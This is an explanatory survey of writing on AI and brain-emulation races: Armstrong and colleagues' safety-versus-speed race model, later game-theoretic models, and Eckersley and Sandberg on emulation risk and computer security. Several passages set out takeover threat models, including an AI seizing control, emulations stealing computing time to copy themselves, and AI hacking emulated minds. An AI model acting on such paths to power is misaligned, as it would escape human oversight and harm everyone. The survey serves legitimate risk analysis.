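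Much of the difference comes from how likely each side thought a single AI was to take over the world. Hanson thought it pretty unlikely, so he gave little weight to the fear that emulation would bring such an AI closer. He gave equally little weight to an argument for hurrying emulation, similar to Salamon's second mechanism, that fast and numerous controllers could restrain an AI as it developed. The "great filter", whatever keeps the universe from filling with visible civilisations, gives people a reason to fear disasters that would leave the universe empty. Hanson argued that it gives them little reason to fear AI, presumably because an AI that destroyed its makers could itself spread through space.

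Hanson favoured emulations partly because they would be very numerous and, he was confident, have lives worth living. A commenter replied that, by Hanson's growth estimates, the era of humanlike emulations might last only a few years and take place mostly within the solar system. Their happiness would therefore matter very little compared with everything that could happen later across the universe, and the important question was what kind of future they led to. This is a good reply to anyone who adds up happiness over the whole future, an approach that Hanson's argument suggests.

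Hanson and Salamon also wanted different kinds of transition. Hanson wanted computing power to be the last required technology to mature, so that nobody would have a hardware surplus and the change would be gradual. Salamon's plan needed a surplus so that a careful leader could gain thousands of years. But a reckless leader could use the same surplus to take over, so the choice between the two plans depends largely on how much one trusts whoever is likely to be ahead.

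### Would a race among emulations be fairer to safety research?

The forum thread on the workshop report also contains the sharpest discussion of who would benefit from the extra subjective time, apparently between Dai and Vladimir Nesov, another regular contributor. Dai thought that even if decision theory were completely solved, the chance of building safe AI would be tiny because so many other problems would remain. He therefore wanted to put off such work until emulation or some other way of increasing intelligence had arrived, unless it became clear that AI would come much sooner.

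Nesov argued that emulation would help safety researchers only if they gained control of it before everyone else. They could then spend thousands of subjective years on safe AI, whereas without emulation he thought humanity probably had 50 to 80 years and at most 150. If the people building AI without safety research also had emulation, both groups would speed up, and unsafe AI would still be more likely to be finished first. He saw no reason to think that gaining control of emulation first would be easier than working out how to build safe AI before emulation arrived.

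Dai answered that the race to emulation would be fairer. Before emulation, safe AI is much harder to build than unsafe AI, so the people working on safe AI need a large advantage in talent and money. In a race to emulation, everyone has to solve the same problem whatever they intend to do with the result, so a small advantage might be enough.

An invented example shows what each of them had right. Suppose an unsafe AI takes 900 researcher-years to build, a safe one takes 2,700, and there are 100 researchers. If 90 of them work on unsafe AI and 10 on safe AI, the unsafe AI arrives in 10 years and the safe one would take 270. The safety side would need more than 75 of the 100 researchers to finish first. If all 100 are emulated at a thousand times human speed, the times fall to under 4 days and about 99 days, and the unsafe AI still arrives first, as Nesov said. But if only the 10 safety researchers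 have emulation, they would finish in about 99 days, so a lead of four months would be enough.

Dai's small margin is worth so much in this example only because the race to emulation is winner-take-all, which also makes the race dangerous. The race would also be somewhat unfair to careful groups, since a team that stopped to test whether its first emulation was sane would lose weeks to one that did not. Neither the Singularity Institute nor the institute at Oxford was in a position to win a race that might cost billions.

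Nesov made the practical objection more generally, saying that safety researchers were unlikely to get more resources than all AI projects combined, and that much would already have gone wrong by the time such a race began. He preferred to consider separately the cases where AI was easy and where it was very hard. If it was easy, people would probably not survive long enough to see emulation, so the work done beforehand was what mattered. If it was very hard, safe AI would be hard too, and everyone would have to rely on what happened after emulation. Since nobody knew which was true, he thought it worth working on safe AI at once. Even an incomplete theory might make the people who developed it prominent enough to have some influence on emulation later.

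They also disagreed about secrecy. Nesov suggested that researchers who feared helping the wrong people could keep working without discussing their results openly. He thought, though, that the community was still too weak to close itself off and its ideas too feeble to be dangerous, and that it should probably turn to secrecy later. Dai replied that secrecy would also reduce the benefits of the work, and that secrets are so hard to keep that even working privately might do more harm than good.

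Dai's best argument does not depend on safety researchers winning the race. He argued that a group that dominated emulation would already have most of what an AI could give it, so it would have no strong reason to risk building one immediately. It could spend subjective years thinking, and might decide that safe AI was the best way forward. Nesov agreed that the group would have no strong reason to hurry, except for "natural stupidity". He concluded that researchers should develop enough of the theory before emulation arrived to give whoever was ahead a respectable argument for deliberate delay.

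## 2013: A mathematical model of teams that trade safety for speed

A leading group's room for caution would depend on the size of its lead, the number of its rivals and how much it minded losing to them. Armstrong and colleagues put these factors into a mathematical model, which they issued as a technical report in October 2013 and published in the journal *AI and Society* in 2016.

### The rules of the race

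The model has n teams. Each has a capability c, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and μ. Each chooses a level of safety s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for total safety. A team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, regardless of the losers' precautions.

Taking full precautions always lowers a team's score by one point, so μ measures how much ability matters compared with haste. If μ is 10, a strong team can usually take every precaution and still win, but if μ is 0.1, the weakest team can overtake the strongest by giving up a tenth of its safety.

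A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team does not care who succeeds, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues left out teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

Enmity depends on how bad the disaster would be, as well as on how much a state dislikes its rival. Suppose a state gains 1 by winning, gains nothing if its rival wins and loses 4 in a disaster. Its rival's victory is 1 point worse than winning, and a disaster is 5 points worse, so its enmity is one-fifth, or 0.2. If it would lose 9 in a disaster, its enmity would be 0.1, even though it likes its rival no better.

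### When nobody knows who is ahead

The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, all n teams choose the same safety level s in equilibrium, and each wins with probability 1/n. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI developers were close to this position, since they knew what staff and money they had but not how hard AI was or which approach would work.

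Let one team lower its safety by a tiny amount ε. It now beats any rival whose capability is less than ε above its own. Wherever the best rival's capability falls, the chance that the team's own lies within ε below it is ε/μ, so its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Each extra win is worth se, because the team gets s instead of the s(1 − e) it would get from a rival's victory. The expected gain is therefore εse/μ. The cost is that the team's project is less safe in the races it would have won anyway, which comes to ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

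se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(ne)

If μ/(ne) is greater than 1, every team takes full precautions. The risk of disaster is 1 − s.

Two teams with μ = 1 and e = 1 both start at full safety. If one gives up a percentage point of safety, its chance of winning rises by one point. This adds 0.01 to its expected payoff, while the lower safety subtracts 0.005. Both teams therefore cut safety until s = 0.5, where a win is worth half as much and the gain from a further cut has fallen to 0.005, equal to the loss. The risk is now 50 per cent. Each team still wins half the time, but its expected payoff has halved. With five teams, each expects to win a fifth of the time and so loses less by cutting. Safety falls to 0.2 and the risk is 80 per cent.

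### When teams know more

If each team knows its own capability x but not its rivals', stronger teams can be more careful. Suppose safety is proportional to capability, so s = kx. An extra unit of capability then adds only 1 − k to a rival's score, and a team that cuts its safety by ε overtakes rivals up to ε/(1 − k) more capable than itself. Its chance of winning, (x/μ)ⁿ⁻¹, rises by a proportion ε(n − 1)/(x(1 − k)). Each extra win is worth kxe, and each win it already expected is worth ε less. Setting gain equal to cost gives

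k = 1/(e(n − 1) + 1)

The most capable team always wins. Its average capability is nμ/(n + 1), so if kμ is at most 1, the risk is 1 − knμ/(n + 1). If kμ is greater than 1, the strongest teams take full precautions and the risk is 1/((n + 1)(kμ)ⁿ).

If every team's capability is public, only the gap Δ between the top two teams matters. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team must reduce its own safety below s − Δ, so winning would be worth less than s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The second team therefore has no reason to overtake if s is at most Δ/e, so the leader chooses s = Δ/e, or s = 1 if Δ is greater than e. The average gap is μ/(n + 1), so the risk is 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) when μ is at most e. For larger μ, the risk is that expression plus (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)μⁿ), because safety cannot exceed 1 even when the gap is greater than e.

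These formulas give the following risks of disaster.

| Teams | μ | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when teams do not know their own or each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak seldom expects to win, and its precautions matter only if it wins, so it loses little by dropping them. Stronger teams then have to drop some of theirs to stay ahead. In the top row, a team that knows it has the highest possible capability chooses a safety level of 0.5, the same as a team that knows nothing, and every other team chooses less. When capabilities are public, the danger comes from close races. With e = 1, a leader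 0.9 ahead can keep a safety level of 0.9 without falling behind, but a leader 0.1 ahead can keep only 0.1.

### Secrecy, mergers and trust

The model supports secrecy less strongly than one reader suggested in the forum thread *A model of AI development*. The reader looked forward to citing it whenever people complained that the Singularity Institute's successor was too secretive. The zeros in the table occur only when teams do not know their own capability, and a laboratory cannot avoid knowing its own progress. If two rivals stop disclosing their progress, the race moves only from the last column to the one before it. That raises the risk from 42 to 56 per cent in one row and lowers it from 42 to 33 per cent in another. With two teams and enmity of 0.5, secrecy starts to help once μ exceeds about 1.67.

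Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommended sharing information about each team's progress when μ and enmity are low, and keeping it secret when either is higher. They doubted that anyone could control that information very much, and warned that secrecy could make it harder to build the trust that agreements need. Their advice does not extend to publishing methods, because that would also change the teams' capabilities, which are fixed in the model.

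They thought the most useful way to change the number of teams was to encourage groups to merge. In the table's top rows, going from five teams to two lowers the risk from 80 to 50 per cent if no team knows any team's capability, and from 83 to 67 per cent otherwise. But having fewer teams can raise the risk when teams know only their own capability and μ is large. At μ = 6 and enmity of 0.5, the risk is 2.1 per cent with two teams and 0.5 per cent with five, because only weak teams take risks and the best of five is seldom weak. Splitting a team would not lower the risk in this way unless its former members forgot how capable their colleagues were.

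The effect of a merger on risk also depends on which teams merge. Suppose three teams have publicly known capabilities of 1, 0.6 and 0.5, with enmity of 1. The leader is 0.4 ahead and the risk is 60 per cent. If the two trailing teams merge and reach 0.9, the risk rises to 90 per cent. If the top two merge and reach 1.2, it falls to 30 per cent. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) reports a similar result for subsidised computing power. A big enough subsidy to one developer can make disaster arbitrarily unlikely, because nobody else can compete, while a small one can raise the risk. Neither calculation counts a safe project controlled by a tyrant as a disaster, so the case for one dominant team leaves out the permanent monopoly that Shulman and Armstrong feared.

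Lower enmity never increases the risk. Armstrong and colleagues suggested reducing it by building trust between nations, sharing discoveries, merging projects and agreeing on common aims. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, added a pledge by every firm to give away part of its winnings. Suppose two firms with μ = 1, enmity of 1 and public capabilities each pledge half, and value a donated dollar at 60 cents. Victory is now worth 0.8 to the winner (0.5 kept and 0.3 given away), and a rival's victory is worth 0.3 instead of nothing. Effective enmity falls from 1 to 0.625, and the risk falls from 67 to 49 per cent. Each firm's expected payoff rises from 0.17 to 0.28, so selfish firms should want to sign. The winner could still refuse to pay, as it could under the profit-sharing treaty of 2011, and Bova and colleagues acknowledged that it might be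 powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings.

### Applying the model to emulation

Armstrong and colleagues did not set values for emulation, so applying their model to it extends their work. Emulation developers would probably know more about their own position than AI developers do. The 2008 roadmap lists what they must scan, model and run, and a team that had emulated a mouse would know roughly how much remained. The column in which nobody knows anything therefore fits emulation poorly. Rivals could also judge each other's progress from large collections of microscopes and published animal emulations, unless the last obstacle was a neuroscience problem that one team could solve in private.

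How much safety slows a team would probably change during the project. Before the first human emulation runs, μ may be high, because who is ahead depends on money, microscopes and computers, and a careless scan produces a model that doesn't work. After that, the leading team must decide whether to spend weeks testing its emulation's sanity and loyalty before making a million copies. If a rival is only weeks behind, μ is low.

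Enmity would be low in Hanson's competitive market, but it may be close to 1 between hostile states if Shulman was right about the prize. Suppose two teams with public capabilities have μ = 2 and enmity of 0.5 while they are scanning. The formula gives a risk of 23 per cent, which rises to 83 per cent if μ falls to 0.5 and enmity rises to 1 once an emulation works. In this example, an agreement that covered only scanning would miss the more dangerous stage.

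The disaster might also be smaller. A deranged emulation that its owners can switch off would mainly harm the project that made it and would give the other teams another chance to win. They would have less reason to hurry than in the model, where a disaster ends the race for everyone.

### What later models changed

In the 2013 model, each team chooses its level of safety once, the highest score always wins, only one team gets the prize, and teams cannot sign treaties. Early readers noticed some of these simplifications. One pointed out in the thread *AI arms race* that a laboratory might become much more careful if its leaders came to believe their current work was an existential risk. Another complained in 2013 that the model ignored reputation, which gives firms a reason to avoid accidents.

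*Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) added luck to the model, so that the team with the lower score sometimes wins. It is still at least as safe for teams to know no one's capabilities as for each to know only its own. But making capabilities public is more dangerous than keeping them private only when small leads nearly always decide the race and enmity is high. When luck matters more, a team in a close race gains less by cutting safety, and openness becomes safer than secrecy. The paper gives the example of American missile-building in the late 1950s, when the air force thought the Soviet Union was far ahead, although by 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

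Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states that choose between pausing and racing with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. If the catastrophe is severe enough, each state does best to pause whatever the other does. If it is less severe, each state may want to pause only if it trusts the other to do the same, or the leader may pause while the laggard races. This departs less from the 2013 model than they say, because a worse disaster is equivalent to lower enmity in that model, and low enough enmity already leads ignorant teams to take full precautions. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is bleaker. When players choose only when to deploy, a catastrophe that hurts them all equally does not affect the choice between moving first and letting a rival do so.

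In a newer paper, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) also found that the number of competitors matters. Dividing the same resources among more firms leads them to put less into safety and more into speed. Above a certain number, firms race even though they expect success to leave them worse off.

Letting teams react to one another makes a bigger difference. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race of many rounds in which careless developers work faster but risk a setback. If they work 1.5 times as fast and the prize is near, regulation helps only when the chance of a setback is between 33 and 78 per cent. Below that range everyone gains from taking the risk, and above it careful developers prevail without regulation.

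In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a similar game in pairs. Raising the maximum risk of a personal setback from 60 to 90 per cent did not significantly change how often they chose unsafe development. In an exploratory analysis of 338 participants, people were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had, and there was weaker evidence that falling behind had the same effect. The setback hurt only the player who suffered it, so the experiment provides little evidence about how people treat a danger to everyone.

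In 2013 a reader imagined a race that worked like a bank run, where either everyone stays careful or everyone rushes. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, found this pattern with two firms that can change speed at any time. Only racing is stable when the risk is low, only restraint is stable when it is high, and either can last in between. Hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm can build up a lead before its rival responds. This is nearly the reverse of the 2013 warning about information. A team that chooses once can use what it learns only to adjust its own precautions, whereas a team that keeps choosing can also agree to slow down only if its rival does.

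Treaties also depend on their parties continuing to choose to comply. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a bargain like the one in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which the leader shares some discoveries and the laggard gives up the dangerous technology. Paying the laggard with money instead may fail, since the leader will stop paying once the laggard is too far behind to resume the race. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to threaten to resume it, so the leader has a reason to keep its word. When the prize is large, the bargain works only if the gap between the two is neither too wide nor too narrow.

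Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, considered what would happen if competing laboratories shared all their findings. In his illustrative calibration, three laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A common limit on research would stretch this to 69 months. If every laboratory published its findings immediately, all three would slow to that pace even without a limit, because none could get ahead. In the 2013 model, however, when it is public knowledge that the top two teams are equal, both drop every precaution, since either can still win by being slightly more reckless. Hurrying gives no such advantage in Gan's model because the other laboratories immediately have whatever one discovers. He adds that real releases come late, leave some research out and also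 reach foreign rivals.

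## 2013 and 2014: Computer security, openness and the timing of emulation

Gan's calculation includes the possibility that a laboratory publishes its findings, but not that someone steals them. This omission matters for emulation because the workers, their training and their loyalties would all be files on a computer, and thieves would want both the files and the computer. Peter Eckersley worked on such security problems as chief computer scientist at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights organisation, where he led the team that wrote encryption tools for the web.

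In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) asked whether anything about emulation made a catastrophe predictable, and whether any policy could make emulation safer. The paper went online in April 2014 as part of the 2013 volume of the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence*. Eckersley and Sandberg gave emulation a "non-zero chance" of appearing within a century, though a forum reader pointed out that this rules out very little. They concluded that the danger probably depends on the order in which researchers solve the problems leading up to emulation. It also seemed to depend heavily on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security.

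### Why a late arrival would be abrupt

The argument about order goes back to Shulman and Sandberg's (2010) *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, a conference talk given in Munich in October 2010. The talk discussed a forecast by several well-known writers on AI that cheap computers would exceed the brain's processing power within a few decades, that somebody would write the software within two decades after that, and that human-level AI would therefore exist before 2060. In a blog post the next day, *Why early singularities are softer*, Sandberg (2010) explained what he and Shulman thought would follow if the software took longer.

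If the software is easy to develop once the hardware exists, human-level AI should arrive early and the change should be fairly gradual. The first such AI will run on about the largest machine its builders can afford, so any intelligence explosion will have to wait for more hardware. If the software is hard, human-level AI should arrive late, after a hardware surplus has built up, and an explosion can follow at once. Sandberg thought it hard to argue coherently for a change that was both late and smooth.

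He and Shulman leaned toward the view that software was the obstacle. Better hardware had helped in chess, computer vision and text processing, but new methods had often helped more. Computing capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of computer scientists twentyfold, but machine intelligence had not improved as radically. This comparison is loose, because it is unclear what a billionfold gain in intelligence would look like. Some work has to wait for an insight or an experimental result, and they doubted that 10,000 people could do in one year what 1,000 could do in ten. The later success of neural networks trained with enormous amounts of computing suggests that they underrated hardware. Their conditional argument still holds, because it covers both the case where software is the obstacle and the case where hardware is.

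Sandberg noted that this applied to emulation too. For scale, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* recently estimated that one human emulation would need the equivalent of 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, which are powerful Nvidia AI chips. Running it would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour, and it would think at up to about five times human speed.

Suppose a company owns a million such chips on the day emulation first works. It can run between 25 and 100 copies. They would attract great scientific interest but make little money, because few employers would pay $20,000 an hour for an engineer. If the company's budget stayed the same and computing became cheaper at the faster of the roadmap's rates, it would take 3.7 years to reach 250 to 1,000 copies. Now suppose the neuroscience takes eleven years longer, while the price of computing falls a thousandfold. For the same money, the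 company can run between 25,000 and 100,000 copies on the first day, a workforce the size of a large corporation's. Each copy costs $20 to $80 an hour, which is less than many human professionals could work for.

Sandberg thought such a sudden change would be dangerous. Most societies would be unprepared, there would be little time to make the machines docile, and the advantage of moving first would tempt developers to compromise on safety. He considered preparing institutions in advance, including incentives to limit arms races and perhaps deliberately slowing Moore's law, the steady improvement in computer chips. But almost nobody would expect the breakthrough, so few people would pay to maintain elaborate protections against it, and he could not think who would want slower chips.

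His alternative was to speed up work on scanning and the relevant neuroscience, which might bring emulation while computers were still barely adequate for it. Eckersley and Sandberg also concluded in their paper that emulation would be broadly safer if it came sooner, because slower processors would make its impact more gradual.

### When sooner does not mean slower

Sandberg's own later work complicates this advice. *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg 2014) simulates 100,000 possible histories in which emulation arrives only when computing, scanning and neuroscience are all ready. It randomly varies how much detail a working emulation needs, how fast computing improves, how long the research takes, and how much the project can spend on computers, from $1 million to $1 billion. Emulation arrives before 2064 in half of the histories in which it arrives at all.

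| Last requirement to be met | Share of histories | Share using older computing data | Emulations that $1 million can run on arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 56% | 32% | 0.001 to 1 |
| Neuroscience | 35% | 51% | Often under 1,000, sometimes billions |
| Scanning | 8% | 17% | Often under 1,000, sometimes billions |

Sandberg warned that the shares depend heavily on the model, which he called mostly a combination of his own guesses. Changing the data is enough to move neuroscience from second place to first. The billions come from histories in which the brain is unexpectedly simple and the breakthrough comes late, and he did not know how seriously to take them.

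In the model, however, hurrying neuroscience can make human emulation arrive earlier and more gently only where neuroscience would otherwise have been the last requirement to be met, which is a third to a half of the histories. Where computing power comes last, finishing the neuroscience earlier does not bring human emulation forward, though AI developers could still use the results.

Emulation also tends to arrive later in the histories where computing power is the last requirement to be met. This is compatible with what Shulman and Sandberg had argued, although it looks like the reverse. If the computing power needed to emulate a brain is fixed, an earlier arrival leaves less to spare. But that requirement is uncertain, and emulation tends to come early when it is low, which may leave plenty to spare. Someone who saw the first emulation working in 2045 could not infer from the date alone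 that the change would be gentle. Sandberg attributed part of the pattern to his assumption that serious research would begin within thirty years.

Moore's law might also stop before the neuroscience is ready, as Eckersley suggested in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Peter Eckersley, May 27, 2015* (2015). Further delay would then add little to the surplus, and the case for hurrying would be much weaker. Eckersley thought engineers would probably find another way to keep increasing computing power, since the brain fits inside a head and works nothing like a silicon chip.

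Most of the emulations in Sandberg's model use far more energy than a living brain, and some of the early ones would need more than the world's electricity production. Scarce computing therefore has one advantage, because an owner could not copy such an emulation very often and a government could not easily hide it. Arms inspectors could look for the power supply even if they could not recognise the software.

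A gradual start could still lead to conflict. If computing power is the last requirement to be met, animal emulations would give governments years of warning, as predicted in the 2008 roadmap. Governments could use those years to negotiate or, as Miller had feared, to race. Slow processors would limit what the winner could do immediately, but how its rivals would react would remain uncertain.

### Scanning many people before running anyone

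Eckersley and Sandberg also thought it might be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understood them, because there would then be more emulations at the start. They called this prediction weaker and more dependent on the scenario.

If scanning is the last technology to arrive, the modelling software will already exist, and the first brain scanned can become the template for an entire workforce. Sandberg's model describes the same outcome, with a few brains used for many emulations. If scanners have instead been in use for ten years before the software works, scans of thousands of people may be available on the first day.

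One danger Eckersley listed in May 2015 was that people with dangerous personalities, such as sociopaths, might gain power through emulation. Using many people as templates for emulations gives some protection against this. Suppose that one candidate in a hundred has a dangerous trait that the tests miss. With a single template, there is a 1 per cent chance that every emulation in the world has the trait. With a thousand templates, some almost certainly have it, but about 990 do not and can help to restrain the rest. Most people would prefer the second risk, provided the thousand get roughly equal shares of the hardware. If one of them can buy most of the machines, the variety will soon disappear.

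This advice can conflict with the advice about processors. If scanning comes early and the neuroscience is finished last, a large surplus of computing power can build up without warning. Both aims are met only if scanning matures first, neuroscience next and computing power last. Hanson had also wanted computing to come last, though he was more eager to speed up the modelling of brain cells than scanning. Nobody in this literature explained how a government could control the order of three fields that advance in different countries and mostly for reasons unrelated to emulation.

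### Why stolen computers could lead to war

Eckersley and Sandberg thought emulation would be comparatively safe if computer owners could essentially enforce their property rights in CPU cycles, or computing time. They thought emulation was more likely to destabilise relations between states if computing time was easy to steal.

Criminals already steal computing time to send spam or guess passwords. An emulation that stole computing time could use it to run copies of itself, which could then break into more computers. In the May interview, Eckersley pointed out that a billionaire who wants power today still has to find and manage capable people, whereas an emulation with a thousand times the resources could gain a thousand times the capacity by copying itself. The copies would share its aims and need little management.

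An intruder who broke into the computers running emulations could erase or alter the emulations, or copy them and put the copies to work. Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain* reports similar concerns from Sandberg, including that people might make bootleg copies of digital minds. A successful intruder might also capture the computers and emulations in working order, whereas bombing a factory destroys it.

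This could make attacking first worthwhile. In an invented example, two states each have enough computers to run 10,000 emulations. A surprise attack would capture machines for 3,000 of them, leaving the attacker ahead by 13,000 to 7,000, and would prevent any attack in return. The damage, sanctions and lost trade would be as bad for the attacker as losing machines for 3,500 emulations. That is more than the 3,000 gained, so greed alone would not justify an attack. But a state that waits may lose 3,000 of its own. Once it thinks there is more than a one-in-six chance that its rival will attack, it does better to attack first. The rival can make the same calculation, and knows that the first state is making it. If security were good enough to limit the theft to 500, neither state would attack, even if it were certain that the other was about to.

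Eckersley described this danger in 2015, though without the arithmetic. He said that groups of emulations with reason to fear one another might have incentives to strike first, and that the attacks might escalate in ways nobody anticipated.

One of the scenarios in the 2014 paper is titled "The Attacker Always Wins". A member of a science-fiction forum found the title intriguing and disturbing in the thread *Link; Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*. If attackers did always win, a government's emulations would be safe only until someone tried to take them. The government could not deter an attack by threatening to retaliate, because it might first lose the machines it would use to do so.

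As a partial remedy, a state could keep some of its computers disconnected from every network, with trusted emulations ready to run on them, much as nuclear powers hide missiles in submarines so that they can answer a surprise attack. Eckersley recommended disconnected backups of critical systems for ordinary security reasons. The state would lose the networked work those computers could have done, and each side would have to believe that the other's reserve was real.

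If defenders nearly always won, by contrast, the world might look more like the one Hanson described in 2008, in which emulation owners compete for customers and rent hardware from one another. Good software security would remove the reward for theft, but it would not prevent physical attacks. A state that was falling behind and afraid of losing its position might still bomb its rival's data centres while its conventional weapons could make a difference.

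States could also start a war by accident while trying to protect themselves. To find out whether a rival is planning an intrusion, a government has to look inside the rival's networks, and the rival may mistake this for an attack because both begin with the same steps. Fast emulations would make such mistakes harder to correct. While a president sleeps for eight hours, emulated officers running at a thousand times human speed would live through eleven months. At five times human speed, they would live through less than two days, which would leave time to wake the president. Slow processors would therefore help here too, whatever the state of computer security.

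The attackers could also be other kinds of AI. The forum member who drew attention to the scenario noted that if such AI came before emulations, a highly competent one would probably find it easy to hack or enslave an emulated person. The assumption that other kinds of AI would come first was more natural by 2026 than it had been in 2014.

### Open code, if the computers are secure

Eckersley and Sandberg's main recommendation, made tentatively, was to work toward emulation with open scientific methods and free or open-source software, meaning programs that anyone may read, change and share. They wrote that openness appears to make the technology safer if the computers that run emulations can be kept secure, but may be more dangerous if insecurity is "deep and unavoidable". They favored openness because they saw some arguments that security might be achievable.

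The risk of publishing emulation software depends on computer security. To run somebody else's emulated engineer, a thief needs the engineer's file, enough machine time and the software that turns the file into a working mind. Publishing the software gives him only one of the three, and developers could publish all the code while keeping each person's scan private. If the owners can protect their files and machines, he gains nothing, while honest groups everywhere can emulate their own volunteers. If he can steal files and machine time at will, keeping the software secret may be the only remaining way to stop him.

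Openness would help in several ways if the condition held. A leader who shared the software would have a smaller lead, and so less chance of seizing control alone. Rivals would have less reason to suspect one another of hiding a breakthrough, which had worried Shulman in 2008. Outsiders could examine the program for hidden changes. That would partly answer the objection that a country with no emulations of its own could not tell whether its treaty inspector was a faithful copy, although the country would still have to trust the chips.

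The benefits of openness are less certain than this suggests. In the 2013 race model, teams that know they are evenly matched drop their precautions, so narrowing the gap can increase the risk. Publishing the software also gives the advantage to whoever owns the most computers. A state with twenty times as many computers as another could run twenty times as many emulations as soon as the code was published, and with a large hardware surplus that would be a very large number. This is a reason to prefer openness when computing is scarce, and it connects the two halves of Eckersley and Sandberg's argument more closely than their separate conclusions suggest.

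Openness would also affect AI developers who have no interest in emulating anyone. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* opposes the research because of what these developers might do with partial emulations. It makes a possible exception if another group has already discovered the brain's most useful methods but has not yet turned them into a dangerous AI. An emulation project could then add little dangerous knowledge, so it might be worth racing to finish, and a short project would be easier to keep secret. This is close to the opposite of open-source development. The disagreement is partly about whether the greater danger is what AI developers will learn, which favors secrecy, or what the owner of the first emulation will do, which favors openness.

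In summarising their conclusions, Eckersley and Sandberg made no recommendation on military funding, state secrecy or regulation, but their advice has implications for all three. An army could pay for open research, as armies have often done, but a classified emulation project would conflict with their advice. A government that followed the advice would have to publish the results of a programme that its generals might regard as decisive. It could not easily reverse that decision, because nobody can recall software that thousands of people have already copied.

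Eckersley was cautious about extending the argument to AI. He noted in May 2015 that large companies were developing most AI in private, which could concentrate power in a few hands. He said that opening up the work might reduce that risk, but that one would have to weigh this against any disadvantages.

### What would secure computers require?

According to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Peter Eckersley, August 4, 2015* (2015), researchers disagreed about whether anyone could build a truly secure system on existing hardware. Eckersley thought they would have to rebuild the hardware from the ground up.

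He gave two main reasons. Chip designers trade security for efficiency, so a machine may leak secret data through its calculation times, power use or radio signals. Computers also contain many smaller computers whose designs date from the 1980s and 1990s, and nobody has rigorously re-engineered them to resist modern attacks. The chips that connect mobile phones to the network, for example, had well-known faults that let an attacker take control of the phone remotely.

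This is consistent with the 2014 paper, whose argument requires only that secure computers be possible, but it affects when to follow the advice. Publishing emulation software before anyone has rebuilt the hardware would mean accepting the danger of openness in the hope that computers would become secure later.

Encryption would only partly protect an emulation. Eckersley said in May that engineers could build computers that stay encrypted at every level, but that nobody did because they were less convenient to work with. Cloud companies often encrypt data in transit, then decrypt it for processing. An emulation stored on a disk could be protected like any other file, but one running on an ordinary server would be exposed, since the server has to read its state to run it. Developers in a race would have reason to choose the more convenient, less secure computers.

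Sharing one open-source program might create another weakness. Some security researchers warn against a "monoculture", in which everyone relies on the same system. That system can be very hard to break into if people have invested heavily in protecting it, but a single successful attack then works everywhere. Eckersley considered it an open question whether variety is safer. With emulation, people copied from the same original would share weaknesses too, as with Shulman's copied inspectors.

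### Sandberg on suffering and extinction

Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, considered how ethical problems should affect policy for developing brain emulation. For emulated animals, whose moral status is uncertain, he proposed a principle of analogy, under which researchers should assume that an emulated mouse may have the same mental properties as a living one and treat it accordingly.

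*Can software suffer?* (2014), the publisher's account of the paper, quotes Sandberg's conclusion that modellers urgently need to guard against suffering in software. It also describes unresolved questions about human emulations, such as what happens legally and morally if someone "kills" one copy while others keep running. Sandberg wrote that early work on the economics of emulation suggested it could be "a massively disruptive force". He also discussed whether emulations could contribute directly to the extinction of humanity and all other life that began on Earth.

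According to the same account, the paper mentions zombies, a philosopher's term for beings that behave exactly like people but have no conscious experience. They are relevant to extinction because a world of emulations might look prosperous but contain nobody who could enjoy it. A treaty that prevented war between states that own emulations would not prevent this outcome.

These concerns complicate the case for open source. Anyone with the software, a scan and enough computing power could run an emulated person in private and mistreat them without any ethics board knowing. A closed project might do the same, but there would be fewer closed projects to inspect. On the other hand, outsiders can scrutinise how an open project treats its first emulated animals, while a military laboratory can refuse to let them in. The argument for a slow start is simpler. If each emulation needs thousands of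 chips, courts might have to decide the rights of a few dozen emulated people before those of millions.

### Does AI help attackers or defenders?

Eckersley and Sandberg's condition concerned the balance between attackers and defenders in computer security before emulations could affect it. Both sides have since begun using AI, which offers some evidence about how capable software might change that balance.

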